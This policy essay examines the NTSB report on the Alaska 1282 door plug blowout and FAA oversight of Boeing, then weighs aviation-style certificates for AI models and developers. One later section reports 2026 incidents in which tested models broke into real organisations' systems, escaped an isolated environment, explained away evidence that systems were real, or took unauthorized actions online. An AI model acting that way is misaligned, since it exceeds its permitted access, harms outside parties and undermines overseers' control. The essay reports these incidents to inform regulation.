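NTSB's final report, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), traces the events that led to the blowout to five damaged rivets. Spirit AeroSystems built the fuselage in Wichita, Kansas, and installed the plug and its bolts in July 2023. The fuselage reached Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, on August 31, and Boeing's staff found the damaged rivets the next day in the frame just ahead of the plug. Spirit's contract workers at Renton had to replace the rivets because one of Spirit's suppliers had installed them.

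On September 6, a Spirit mechanic recorded that he had done so. Boeing's inspectors found that someone had only painted over the rivets. Spirit later explained that the mechanic had confused the aircraft with another. Spirit then argued that the damage was acceptable, and Boeing again refused to accept it. So far, the inspectors had done their job well. Meanwhile, the aircraft continued along the production line, and other crews installed seats and wall panels everywhere except around the plug.

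To replace the rivets, workers had to open the plug. Boeing did not let Spirit's staff undo finished work, so a Boeing employee had to open it. On September 17, a note in Boeing's tracking system reminded staff to write a removal record before removing anything. This record cancels the inspectors' earlier approval of the finished work, lists the steps for putting everything back, and specifies who must sign for each step.

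Someone opened the plug the next morning without writing a removal record. Only Boeing's door team was allowed to open or close plugs, and its most experienced member was on leave that day and the next. None of the door staff on duty had ever opened a plug, and none said they knew who had opened this one.

Spirit's workers replaced the rivets. On the evening of September 19, somebody closed the plug when nobody from the door team was at work. A photograph that an employee sent to a colleague at about 6:39 p.m. shows the plug in place, with no bolts in the three visible positions.

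The following day, an inspector approved the rivet job after checking that every recorded step had a signature. She did not look at the aircraft, where wall panels already covered the plug. Investigators never established who had opened or closed the plug. Boeing kept its security video for only 30 days, so the recordings were gone by the time of the accident.

Alaska Airlines received the aircraft about three months before the blowout. As it flew, vibration and flexing moved the plug upward by fractions of an inch. The gap around the plug could grow by at most about half an inch before the plug came free, and a pilot walking around the aircraft was unlikely to notice a change that small.

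### What Boeing knew about removals

Boeing's instruction on removals was more than 50 pages long and linked to other instructions. It listed more cases in which employees did not need a record than cases in which they did. Boeing had revised it substantially 11 times since 2013. Between 2018 and 2023, 16 compliance problems involved the instruction. Boeing reported nine of them to the FAA, and the FAA found the other seven. One of the 16 involved a wing panel that came off in flight.

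Boeing often responded by reminding employees of the rules. From 2020 through 2023, it sent them 12 alerts about removals, including one in July 2023, eight weeks before somebody opened the door plug.

The workforce had also become less experienced. Boeing shed employees after the MAX crashes and during the pandemic, then hired quickly from 2022, often taking on people who had never worked in manufacturing. A Boeing executive estimated that the share of employees with more than 10 years' experience had fallen from about half to 25 or 30% in a decade. The company did not formally assess this risk. New members of the door team learned routine jobs from their colleagues, but workers rarely needed to open a plug, so the new members had few chances to learn how.

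A search of Boeing's records after the accident found 62 earlier occasions, on 28 aircraft, when workers had opened or removed a door plug, each with the required record. The search could not find plugs opened without a record, so it does not show that workers always made one.

Inspections of the aircraft provided better evidence. The FAA grounded the MAX 9 the day after the blowout until airlines had checked the plugs, and the airlines found all the bolts in place on 169 other aircraft. Missing bolts were therefore rare, affecting about one aircraft in 170. But workers could have left the bolts out only where they had opened a plug. If they had opened plugs on only the 28 aircraft with recorded openings and the Alaska aircraft, the rate was one in 29.

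Boeing also had a safety management system, which it had agreed to create in a 2015 settlement with the FAA. In June 2023, Boeing began using the system to assess the risks of removals, but it had not finished by the time of the accident. The NTSB later interviewed 15 people who worked on or around the production line, and none could explain what a safety management system was.

### What the FAA's inspectors missed

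From October 2022 to September 2023, the FAA carried out 76 audits at Renton, 53 of them on particular products. The inspectors recorded 68 alleged violations, but none referred to the removals instruction, even though the agency had been dealing with Boeing about problems with it for years. The FAA had accepted each of Boeing's corrective actions, but the problems had continued.

The NTSB blamed the way the FAA planned its audits and kept its records. Inspectors knew of past trouble with removals, but the agency's systems did not help them recognize a recurring problem with one procedure. The FAA normally destroyed enforcement records five years after closing a case. It put Renton in its highest risk category, but that rating did not help much, because the factory's size and reliance on suppliers would have put it there however well it was run.

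The NTSB attributed the accident to Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its workers, and listed the FAA's ineffective surveillance as a contributing factor. Jennifer Homendy, the board's chair, said the deficiencies "should have been evident to Boeing and to the FAA", according to the NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025).

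Delegation does not explain this failure, because the FAA had stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and was responsible for certifying the Alaska aircraft itself. By the time of certification, wall panels hid the plug, and with no record that it had been removed, an FAA inspector had no more reason than a Boeing employee to look behind them.

### The 2024 factory audit

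After the blowout, the FAA spent six weeks auditing the 737 production line and Spirit. Boeing failed 33 of 89 product audits and Spirit failed seven of 13, according to New York Times figures in Axios' *Boeing 737 Max production plagued by numerous problems, FAA audit finds* (2024). FLYING's *FAA Boeing Audit Illuminates 737 Production Issues* puts Spirit's failures at six.

Michael Whitaker, then the FAA's administrator, said the problems went beyond "paperwork issues" and included how workers managed their tools and the order in which they did jobs. According to Airport Technology, some technicians seemed to lack the knowledge they needed, and Boeing failed a check involving the door plug.

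Some departures from procedure are harmless, so Boeing's failure rate of 37% does not mean that 37% of its aircraft were unsafe. In January 2024, for example, investigators saw a Spirit mechanic use petroleum jelly to ease a door plug's seal into place, although the drawing called for a lubricant such as dish soap. Spirit's engineers concluded that the jelly would do no damage. But a missing removal record might also have looked like a minor lapse, so an auditor who finds that one is missing has to check the work it should have covered.

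The audit also went further than the FAA's usual inspections, so its results can't show whether Boeing's work had worsened since the year before.

### Limiting production

In January 2024, the FAA told Boeing to build no more than 38 MAX aircraft a month, a limit Reuters called unprecedented in *Boeing wins FAA approval to hike 737 MAX production to 42 planes* (China Daily, 2025). The agency also put more inspectors in the Renton and Wichita factories and began hiring more than 15 others. It required Boeing to write a plan to improve quality, and senior FAA officials met with the company every week to discuss its progress.

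To track that progress, Boeing and the FAA refined six measures:

- the share of employees proficient at their jobs
- hours spent correcting defects that had come from suppliers or Boeing's own parts factories
- shortages of parts
- hours of rework on each aircraft in final assembly
- jobs still unfinished when an aircraft left the factory
- defects that got past the people responsible for completing and checking the work

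Several of these figures could have served as warnings in the Alaska case, because the rivets needed rework after a supplier's mistake and the job was still unfinished near the end of the production line. But a company can improve such figures by recording fewer problems, so inspectors have to compare them with what they see on the aircraft.

According to Rappler, Whitaker hoped in March 2024 to settle within 30 days what Boeing would have to achieve before it could build faster. Making faster production depend on these conditions gave Boeing a financial reason to improve. The FAA proposed a fine of only about $3.1 million in September 2025. If Boeing received $50 million for each MAX, holding it to 38 a month instead of 42 would delay $200 million in sales every month. Boeing could recover most of that money later, but it would have to pay for idle capacity in the meantime.

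The limit had less effect than these figures suggest. Investigations and a strike that closed factories for almost eight weeks kept output well below 38 a month in 2024, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025). Boeing did not reach a steady 38 until the second quarter of 2025, according to CAPA, an aviation research firm. The FAA raised the limit that October, so the limit could have held back steady production for only about six months.

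Renton had been building about 30 to 38 aircraft a month before the accident, so the limit of 38 a month would not have slowed the line on which workers left out the bolts. Its main effect was to keep Boeing from returning to its pre-2018 rate of 52 a month while many of its employees were still learning their jobs.

### How Boeing regained its authority

Boeing's ODA was due to expire in May 2025. In a Senate Commerce Committee letter that April (2025), Senator Maria Cantwell urged the FAA to address several concerns before renewing it. The agency saw improvements "in most areas" (quoted in Air Freight News) and renewed the authorization from June 1 until the end of May 2028, unless it intervenes sooner.

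The FAA was more cautious about returning to Boeing the power to issue airworthiness certificates. It had withdrawn that power for the MAX in 2019 and, because of production problems, for the 787 in 2022. From September 29, 2025, Boeing and the agency issued certificates in alternating weeks for some aircraft of both types, according to FAA (2025). This freed government inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly before panels covered the work. An inspector at that stage might have noticed the open plug on the Alaska aircraft and asked for the removal record.

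On July 20, 2026, the FAA returned the power in full for both types. It said that over eight months, its findings about production quality had been comparable whether it or Boeing issued the certificates. This was an unusually direct comparison of delegated work with the government's own, because the aircraft came from the same factories in the same period. A large difference would therefore have suggested that one group of inspectors was more thorough.

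However, the FAA announced the result without giving the number of defects, and Boeing's staff knew the agency was watching them. Similar results could also mean that both groups were missing the same defects.

The FAA raised the production limit to 42 planes a month on October 17, 2025, after what it described as extensive reviews of the production lines (Yamat and Funk, 2025). By June 2026, Boeing was building between 42 and 47 a month and had a long-term target of 63 (Corry, *Boeing moves to advance 737 MAX production rate*, 2026). In September 2026, its chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, said output was taking longer to stabilize at 47 a month because the company could not make wings fast enough (Airways, *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX*).

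The FAA also approved the designs of the last two versions of the MAX in 2026. It certified the smallest, the MAX 7, in August (Gulf News, *US regulators grant long-awaited Boeing 737 MAX 7 certificate*, 2026) and the largest, the MAX 10, in October after nearly 1,000 test flights (Boeing, 2026). The second approval triggered new safety requirements for the whole MAX fleet, according to Ryan's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (2026). Because design and production approvals are separate, the FAA could decide whether each version was safe without also deciding how many aircraft Boeing could build.

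### Did Boeing's conduct change?

Boeing made several changes that address what went wrong at Renton. It revised the removals instruction in June 2024, and only employees with extra training can now start a removal record. New members of the door team must watch each required task, do it with help and then do it 10 times under supervision. Aircraft can no longer move to the next position with critical jobs unfinished unless Boeing has assessed the risk and planned how to control it.

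Boeing and Spirit also designed extra catches that hold the plug even if all four bolts are missing. Workers cannot install the wall panel unless the catches are engaged, and removed bolts hang from cords so others can see they are loose. In May 2025, Boeing expected to put these parts on new aircraft in 2026, once the FAA had certified them. The redesign may be the most dependable of the improvements, because it does not require employees to remember a procedure.

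It is harder to say whether Boeing now makes fewer mistakes overall. Homendy said in June 2025 that Ortberg, who had become chief executive the previous summer, had made many safety improvements but that more was needed, according to OPB (2025). The FAA's decisions to restore Boeing's powers also suggest progress. But the FAA had also accepted Boeing's earlier corrective actions on removals, which did not work.

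A repeat of the 2024 audit, in which Boeing failed 33 of 89 checks, would be more informative. If Boeing failed 20 of 89 comparable checks in the repeat, a difference that large would have only about a 3% probability under an unchanged underlying failure rate. The FAA does not appear to have published such a repeat.

Even a clear improvement might not be the agency's doing. Boeing had a new chief executive, airlines were inspecting its work more closely, and low production in 2024 left more time for training. The NTSB had planned to survey Boeing's employees about safety culture in October 2024 but cancelled the survey because of the strike. It thought that by then their answers would not accurately reflect conditions in September 2023.

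Still, the FAA's pressure probably helped. Several of the changes were part of the plan the FAA had demanded, and Boeing needed the agency's consent to raise production. It is less clear that the improvements will last once Boeing has the permissions it wanted.

### Restraining a company with one large rival

Airbus is the only other company that builds large airliners in comparable numbers, so the FAA cannot easily threaten to close Boeing's factories. At 47 aircraft a month, Boeing would need more than eight years to build the 4,870 MAXs that Corry says were on order. Airbus could not quickly replace that production. If the FAA revoked Boeing's production certificate, airlines would run short of aircraft and suppliers would lay off skilled workers. Boeing's managers know how much pressure the agency would face to reverse the decision.

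The FAA has nevertheless imposed heavy costs on Boeing. But it grounded the MAX in 2019 only after two crashes, and it limited production after the door plug blowout. The 787 is a better example of the FAA restraining Boeing before a disaster, because the agency took over issuing airworthiness certificates for the plane due to production problems, when no 787 had crashed.

Partial measures are more credible than closure because airlines still receive aircraft. A limit on growth is particularly practical because it delays the manufacturer's additional sales without disrupting current deliveries. But it also hurts airlines that need more aircraft, and it puts no pressure on the manufacturer if the company could not build faster anyway.

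The FAA can still take back delegated work or limit production if quality declines, but it must first notice the decline. In October 2024, the Transportation Department's inspector general found weaknesses in the agency's audits similar to those the NTSB later described. The FAA gave itself until March 2028 to finish correcting them, so its inspectors may still have trouble recognizing a recurring problem like the one with removals.

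## Whether separate approvals would fit AI models, developers and deployers

Aviation's separate approvals let a regulator go to whoever can correct a problem, be it the designer, the factory, the owner of one aircraft or the airline. AI has a similar chain of companies, in which a developer trains a model, other businesses often adapt it, and a deployer puts the result to use.

A model's weights are the numerical values that training produces. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model or fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Most of aviation's approvals roughly correspond to one of these activities.

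| Aviation approval | Possible AI counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Type certificate | Approval of one version of a model, with its safeguards | Nobody can list all the model's uses in advance |
| Supplemental type certificate | Approval of a modified model | Changes can be very cheap, and the company making them may know little about the original |
| Production certificate | Approval of the developer's control over training, weights and updates | Copies are exact, so mistakes happen before copying |
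| Airworthiness certificate | A check that a deployer is running the approved version with approved settings | Comparing two files is easy, but settings and connected software vary |
| Operator certificate | Approval of a deployer for particular uses | AI has vastly more deployers than aviation has airlines |
| Experimental certificate | Permission to train and test a model before its approval | A model under test can cause harm anywhere its network connection reaches |

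The FAA issues experimental certificates for aircraft whose designs it has not approved, so that companies can test them under restrictions.

### One model, from training to a hospital

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes adapting the FAA's approval of designs to the most capable AI models. A developer would need the regulator's permission before starting any training run above a high computing threshold. The developer would describe the model, estimate how its abilities would grow, and show that the agreed safety and security measures were in place. During training, the regulator would write the requirements for release, and the developer would plan experiments to meet each one. If the finished model passed, the regulator would issue conditions for its use and instructions for keeping it safe.

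An airliner must normally meet the requirements in force when the company applied for certification. If a regulator instead wrote an AI model's requirements during training, it could respond to abilities that nobody predicted. But the regulator and developer would then be negotiating over the requirements after the developer had spent much of the money, when a refusal would be most expensive.

Suppose a developer takes a model through this process and the regulator approves it as a general assistant. A software vendor then fine-tunes the model on clinical notes so that it can summarize patient records. A hospital buys the product and connects it to its records system, and doctors read the summaries before prescribing. Months later, a nurse notices that a summary left out a patient's penicillin allergy.

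An inspector could find out who has to fix the missing allergies by having the original model, the vendor's fine-tuned version and the hospital's installation summarize the same 1,000 records. If the original omits an allergy in four summaries, the vendor's version in 30 and the hospital's in 31, the fine-tuning probably caused most of the errors. The vendor must then correct its product for every customer. If all three omit about 30, the original model already had the weakness. If only the hospital's figure is high, its records system may be cutting off long files before the model reads them.

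Inspectors can therefore often tell whether a defect is in every copy of a model or was introduced by a particular deployer. This is easier than with aircraft because they can run the same case through each version as often as they like. But they need access to all three versions, and the developer may have replaced the original since the error occurred. Some faults also can't be attributed to one company alone. For example, the model might handle very long records slightly worse than short ones, which would hardly matter until a hospital with unusually long records bought the product.

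#### If the developer publishes the weights

Many developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. With such a model, the vendor could adapt its own copy, and the hospital could run the product on its own computers. The regulator could still order both to stop using a dangerous version, much as an airworthiness directive can ground an aircraft type. But it could not give that order to users it did not know about, and the developer could not recall their copies. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) also notes that developers lose control of models released this way.

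Mistakes at release are much harder to reverse when a model's weights are public. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can add a filter for everyone overnight, but someone who has downloaded the weights can remove the safeguards and ignore any later correction. The US government may also have trouble preventing publication. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

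Published weights do have safety advantages. The hospital could keep a version it had tested, without worrying that the developer might change it. Outside researchers could study the model more closely. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), prepared by a group of academic experts at the governor's request, notes that developers of open-weight models have on average disclosed more than other developers about how they build their models.

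### Identical copies

A factory can build a bad aircraft from a good design, but a computer copies a model's weights exactly, and a simple check can confirm that two files match. A regulator would therefore have little reason to inspect each copy. The important mistakes happen earlier, such as when an engineer includes unreviewed data, releases the wrong version, or changes the standing instructions that accompany every user's request. Poor security might also let a thief copy the weights.

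The AI equivalent of a production certificate would cover the developer's control of these steps. Records would be as important as they were for Boeing's door plug. If an engineer changes a model's instructions without recording the change, the company may not know to repeat the safety tests.

Identical copies also share every weakness. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) compares AI with human operators, who are unlikely to all fail in the same way because they differ. A hospital with 50 doctors has some protection if one of them habitually overlooks allergies, but less if all 50 rely on a model that does. On the other hand, a developer can test one copy of a model thoroughly and apply the results to the rest, whereas testing every human operator in depth is impractical.

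Experience with identical copies accumulates quickly too. If hospitals produced 3 million summaries with one version and none contained a serious error, the 3/T calculation used earlier for flight hours would put the serious error rate below one in a million, with 95% confidence. This works only if someone would have noticed the errors and the records being summarized stay similar. Each major update also weakens the evidence, because confidence from a service record relies on a stable design.

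### Open-ended uses

General-purpose models have no counterpart to the operating limits in a type certificate, such as a maximum speed and weight. The same model may write advertising copy, search for security flaws and advise someone with chest pain, and its developer can't test it for every situation. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that AI differs from aviation software partly because its uses are unpredictable and it may gain abilities nobody foresaw.

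Regulators could respond by reviewing the product and the model separately. They could approve the hospital product for summarizing adult patients' records, much as the FAA approves an airline for particular kinds of flying, without judging whether the underlying model is useful in general. They would examine the model itself only for dangers that its abilities pose wherever it is used, such as help with building biological weapons. One regulator could then assess the product's handling of discharge summaries and another the model's knowledge of virology, without either needing the other's expertise.

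An equivalent of the operator certificate makes sense only for a few deployers. Hospitals, for example, already answer to health regulators, who could add AI to what they inspect. But approving every business that answers emails with a chatbot would cost far more than most of the chatbots' mistakes. It would also be hard to keep people within an approved use. A doctor who trusts a product approved for writing summaries might start asking it about doses, and the hospital would be responsible for noticing.

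### The missing failure rate

AI regulators have no agreed equivalent to aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) describes this as a serious gap and cites the aviation software standard DO-178 as evidence that measurable limits are possible. It reports that no commercial aircraft crash on record resulted from a failure in software certified under the standard.

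That gives the standard too much credit, since following it does not produce a failure rate for software. The crash record also leaves out software that correctly follows dangerous requirements, as MCAS did.

Aviation's example supports setting stricter requirements for more serious harm, even without a reliable number. But an AI regulator would have to decide what to count. Errors per summary might suit the hospital product. For a model that works alone for hours, an error count may be of little use if a single error can spoil the whole task.

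Deliberate misuse is harder to treat this way, because calculations for aircraft parts do not have to allow for an opponent looking for the weak point. Suppose a model wrongly answers one in 10,000 requests for help with a weapon. Someone who asked once would almost certainly get a refusal, but a program that sent 10,000 varied requests would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one answer, if the attempts were independent. Real attackers do better because they learn from refusals.

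### Modified models

A company that adds new wingtips to an approved airliner needs a supplemental type certificate. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) treats this as a possible precedent for modified models, because the FAA considers how the change affects the whole aircraft, not just the new part. Regulators also ask for more evidence when a change is more extensive. Review of modified models might likewise range from little or none for minor changes to a full reassessment for major ones.

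Deciding which changes are major is difficult. Lawmakers often use the amount of computation as a guide because it can be counted. Training takes roughly six calculations per weight for each word or fragment of a word. If the hospital vendor fine-tunes a model with 100 billion weights on 100 million fragments, it performs about 6 × 10^19 calculations. If the developer used 3 × 10^25 calculations to train the original, the vendor's change takes one 500,000th as many.

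But a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards. A rule based on computation alone would miss this, just as the percentage of the 737 that Boeing redesigned would not have shown how important MCAS was. Williams and colleagues therefore suggest looking at what the change does.

Under one proposed approach, a company that modifies a model would have duties only if the original was already regulated. The company must also have knowingly altered the safeguards in a significant way, or have had some other reason to think it might have raised the risk to an unacceptable level. Such reasons would include a warning from the original developer, or evidence that the modified model performs much better at tasks in a high-risk field. The company would then have to register with the regulator and show either that the risk remained acceptable or that it had taken effective precautions.

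The hospital vendor would probably have no duties under this approach, because it did not change the safeguards or make the model more dangerous. That is reasonable for a rule about large-scale harm, but patients would still need a separate rule about medical products.

Williams and colleagues would start with voluntary guidance and duties on the original developers, such as limiting some kinds of modification. They would regulate those who modify models only if enough harm still occurred. Their caution is understandable, because modifiers range from individuals to large corporations, and many lack the information to assess what they have changed. But waiting for harm is a poor policy for the worst dangers. It also leaves the regulator little to do about open-weight models, since the developer can't enforce any limits after publishing them.

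### The case for licensing models

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made an influential early case for licensing. Its 24 contributors included employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two leading developers. The paper argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a released model, and that models can spread quickly through theft or publication. A license can prevent harm that a fine would punish only afterward.

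The paper reserved licensing for activities that could cause large-scale harm other rules could not control. In 2023, it did not consider released models to have reached that point. Licensing is much easier to argue for now. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Mythos had hacking abilities serious enough to prompt a new federal policy.

A license could come with conditions. If tests found a severe risk in some uses, the developer might release the model only for other uses, or only to customers whose identity it had checked. If the tests were inconclusive, the developer could accept extra restrictions and spend perhaps a year watching for problems. Aviation regulators can similarly approve an aircraft with operating limits and change those limits later.

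Anderljung and colleagues also set out the main objections. Premature rules might keep poor tests in use for years. The paperwork might burden small companies more than large ones, and a regulator without its own experts might come to depend on the developers it regulates. Aviation history supports the worry about expertise, because the FAA struggled to judge new computer systems even with decades of experience. Speed is also an obstacle, because an application to certify an airliner normally stays open for five years, while a leading AI developer may release several important models in a single year.

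These objections apply more strongly to a full review of each model than to a narrow one, in which a regulator could check for a few severe dangers and leave customers to judge ordinary quality. But the regulator could refuse a license with confidence only if its tests measured those dangers well, and Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that such tests were at an early stage.

### Regulating the company instead

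In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that regulation should focus less on models and more on the companies that make them. Under this entity-based regulation, rules would apply to a developer because of its own characteristics, such as how much it spends each year on AI research or computing. The rules would often concern the developer's procedures and activities. Ball and Ramakrishnan would keep some rules about models and their uses, but in a smaller role.

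Their approach suits the way developers work. Good security protects all of a company's weights, including those of models it never intends to sell. An effective system for reporting concerns carries over from one model to the next, so the regulator does not have to start again with each release. Before it starts training, a company can tell from its budget whether the rules apply.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* casts doubt on thresholds based on ordinary company characteristics, such as headcount. A headcount rule might miss some leading developers, which have few employees compared with other large businesses, and might catch a huge retailer that was only experimenting with AI. A threshold based on AI spending avoids much of this problem, although accountants would have to decide which expenses counted.

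The report's other objection, that small organizations can develop influential and potentially risky models, is harder to answer. It cites the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. A developer may build something dangerous without reaching the spending threshold if techniques improve or if it can learn from a rival's model. Lowering the threshold would catch more of these companies, but also many harmless ones.

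Thresholds based on training computation have similar weaknesses. The report recommends using them only as a first filter, because computation does not show how people will use a model and better methods make any fixed number out of date. Test results measure danger more directly, but they arrive after training, too late to decide who should have protected the weights during training. The number of users is known only after release.

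LawAI, a legal research organization, preferred computing thresholds to company-level ones, provided that lawmakers combined them with other measures and could update them easily. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, wants laws on frontier AI (the most advanced models) to focus on models with exceptional abilities, under a definition that changes with the technology. It wants other laws to deal with harm from how people use AI.

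Aviation approves both companies and designs. A production certificate is largely entity-based, while a type certificate depends on the design. Neither is enough alone. Boeing was an approved manufacturer when it developed the unsafe MCAS software, and a 737 MAX later left its factory without the bolts that secure the door plug, although the design had been approved. It would be sensible to assess a developer's security and internal controls at the company level, and to check separately each model whose abilities could cause a disaster.

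### Why approval at release can come too late

Anderljung and colleagues doubted in 2023 that licensing only a model's release would be enough, because thieves could steal a model before release and developers often use new models internally first. They suggested that some developers might also need a license for training, and cited the FAA's experimental certificates as a precedent. An aircraft with such a certificate must normally stay within an assigned area until its operator has shown that it is controllable and has no hazardous characteristics.

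Several incidents in 2026 illustrate this concern. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic's models had entered the real computer systems of three organizations without permission during tests. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

Anthropic later found a fourth incident and published a fuller assessment in September. All four occurred in tests of hacking ability that the company regularly runs before releasing a model. An outside partner had built the tests and mistakenly left them connected to the internet, although the models had been told in their instructions that they had no access. The models were running without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products.

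One of the four models was an internal research model, so a rule that applied only at release might never have covered it. A regulator would eventually have reviewed the other models, but only after the tests in which they caused the harm. The regulator would probably have required similar tests, so a release license could increase risky testing unless it came with rules for conducting the tests.

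Anthropic's usual checks before release had given no warning of misbehavior this serious. The company at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real systems because they thought the systems were simulated. After further analysis, it concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real. It found no sign that the models had tried to hide their actions or had goals of their own.

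The revision matters for regulation because the two explanations require different remedies. If the only problem was the connection, the company has to isolate its tests properly. If the models also reason badly about possible harm, it has to change how it trains them. In a later simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of trials, and two newer models did so in about 30%. Anthropic cautions that these figures may not apply to real situations.

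Anthropic also took until August to identify the earliest incident, which happened in January. Its first search, of about 141,000 test records, had missed it. The company then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. As with the recurring sensor fault on aircraft, a reporting deadline would not have helped until someone noticed the problem.

A testing permit could have required someone to confirm that each test environment had no route to the internet, which is a fairly simple check. It could also have required live monitoring and a way to stop a test, since some runs lasted more than 30 hours. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

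Isolation alone isn't enough, because testers sometimes need to see how a model behaves online. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorized actions. Any rules for risky tests would therefore have to cover government testers too.

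### Which companies and products current laws cover

No major Western law yet requires all the approvals in the aviation scheme. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to aviation's division of responsibilities, with separate duties for providers of models, providers of products built on them, and deployers. The American state laws focus on developers of the most advanced models.

| Law or policy | Who has duties | What brings them under the rules | Is government approval necessary before release? |
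|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Model providers and a few companies that modify models | The model's general abilities, with stricter duties for the most advanced | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers of the system | The intended use | No, though an outside body must check some products |
| California's SB 53 | Developers | Training computation and, for most duties, annual revenue | No |
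| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers | Similar to California's | No |
| US federal framework of 2026 | Developers of the most capable models | Criteria the government has not published | Officially no |

#### The European Union

Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must generally document them and give useful information to companies that build on them. Open models are exempt from these duties unless they pose "systemic risk". The law presumes such a risk if training took more than 10^25 calculations. The provider must then also test the model for serious dangers, reduce them, protect the weights and report serious incidents. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that the European Commission can also use other criteria to identify systemic risk, such as the number of business users.

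A company that modifies a general-purpose model can become a provider itself. The Commission's 2025 guidelines set a rough threshold at one-third of the computation used to train the original model. The hospital vendor would be far below it. But if the vendor intended its summaries to guide treatment, its product would probably count as a medical device. If the device rules also required an outside assessment, the product would probably count as a high-risk AI system too. The vendor would then have to manage risks and keep technical records. The hospital would have to follow the vendor's instructions, monitor how the system worked and assign competent people to oversee it.

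These duties do not apply yet because an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them when it took effect on July 27, 2026. According to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, the rules for high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as hiring, start on December 2, 2027. Those for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, including many medical devices, start on August 2, 2028. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments also give the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement. The Omnibus's full title, quoted in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), shows that it also changes the EU's basic aviation regulation.

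The testing incidents exposed a gap in the Act. It generally does not apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Anthropic meant its tests to run in a simulation, but they reached real systems, so lawyers could argue over whether that exception applies.

#### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, combines the model-based and entity-based approaches. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations, but most of its duties fall only on those with annual revenue, including affiliates', above $500 million. These large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, which approval at release would not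 cover.

A developer must publish a report on a new frontier model before releasing it, but does not need the state's permission to release it. The developer normally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident. That term is defined so narrowly that it might not cover a model breaking into outside computers during a test if no one was injured.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing on changes that brought it close to California's law. The act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Neither law would help the patient with the penicillin allergy, because both are about catastrophes and neither regulates the hospital's use of AI. The patient would depend on medical regulation and ordinary negligence law.

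### The 2026 withdrawal of two Anthropic models

The US federal government intervened more directly on June 2, 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order creating a "voluntary framework" for government access to advanced models before release. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that the order expressly states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing, yet calls for a government benchmark that could show when a model has become dangerous. A licensing system would need such a benchmark.

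Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public use until July 1. Meanwhile, OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The government had approved a broad launch by July 8, according to an Axios report cited in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

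Adam Conner argues that a company can hardly treat a request as voluntary after seeing what happened to a competitor. The administration finished its framework in August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or who could see it.

The episode shows that a government can quickly withdraw a model that runs on servers the developer controls. That is closer to grounding a fleet than many people might have expected. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

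The June order followed a much weaker procedure than aviation's. The FAA must find an unsafe condition before it issues an airworthiness directive, and a company can appeal the suspension of a certificate. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticized the order for lacking formal tests and agreed thresholds, and for disrupting customers after the models were in use. The administration was also in a legal dispute with Anthropic, so even a sound decision could look like retaliation.

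Its legal basis was doubtful too. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog called export control law a strained fit. In 2025, the Commerce Department had rescinded the rule that would have created a control category for model weights. The government could argue instead that a foreign user might obtain controlled information from the model, but the department had said that potential access to information did not count as releasing it.

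Conner wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict dangerous models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Ordinary licensing would also need legislation, since no federal agency has clear authority to approve models before release. If courts treat a model's code or output as protected speech, the law would probably have to set clear standards and short deadlines, and require the government to justify each refusal.

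## Who could check AI companies on a regulator's behalf

AI developers already test their most advanced models for dangerous abilities before release, usually against safety policies they wrote themselves. This isn't delegation, because a delegate applies a public authority's standard and can be overruled or removed by that authority. A developer applying its own policy chooses the standard, the tests and the testers, and it can rewrite the policy if a result is inconvenient. In aviation's terms, the developer's tests are a showing of compliance, and for most AI models nobody outside the company makes a finding of compliance.

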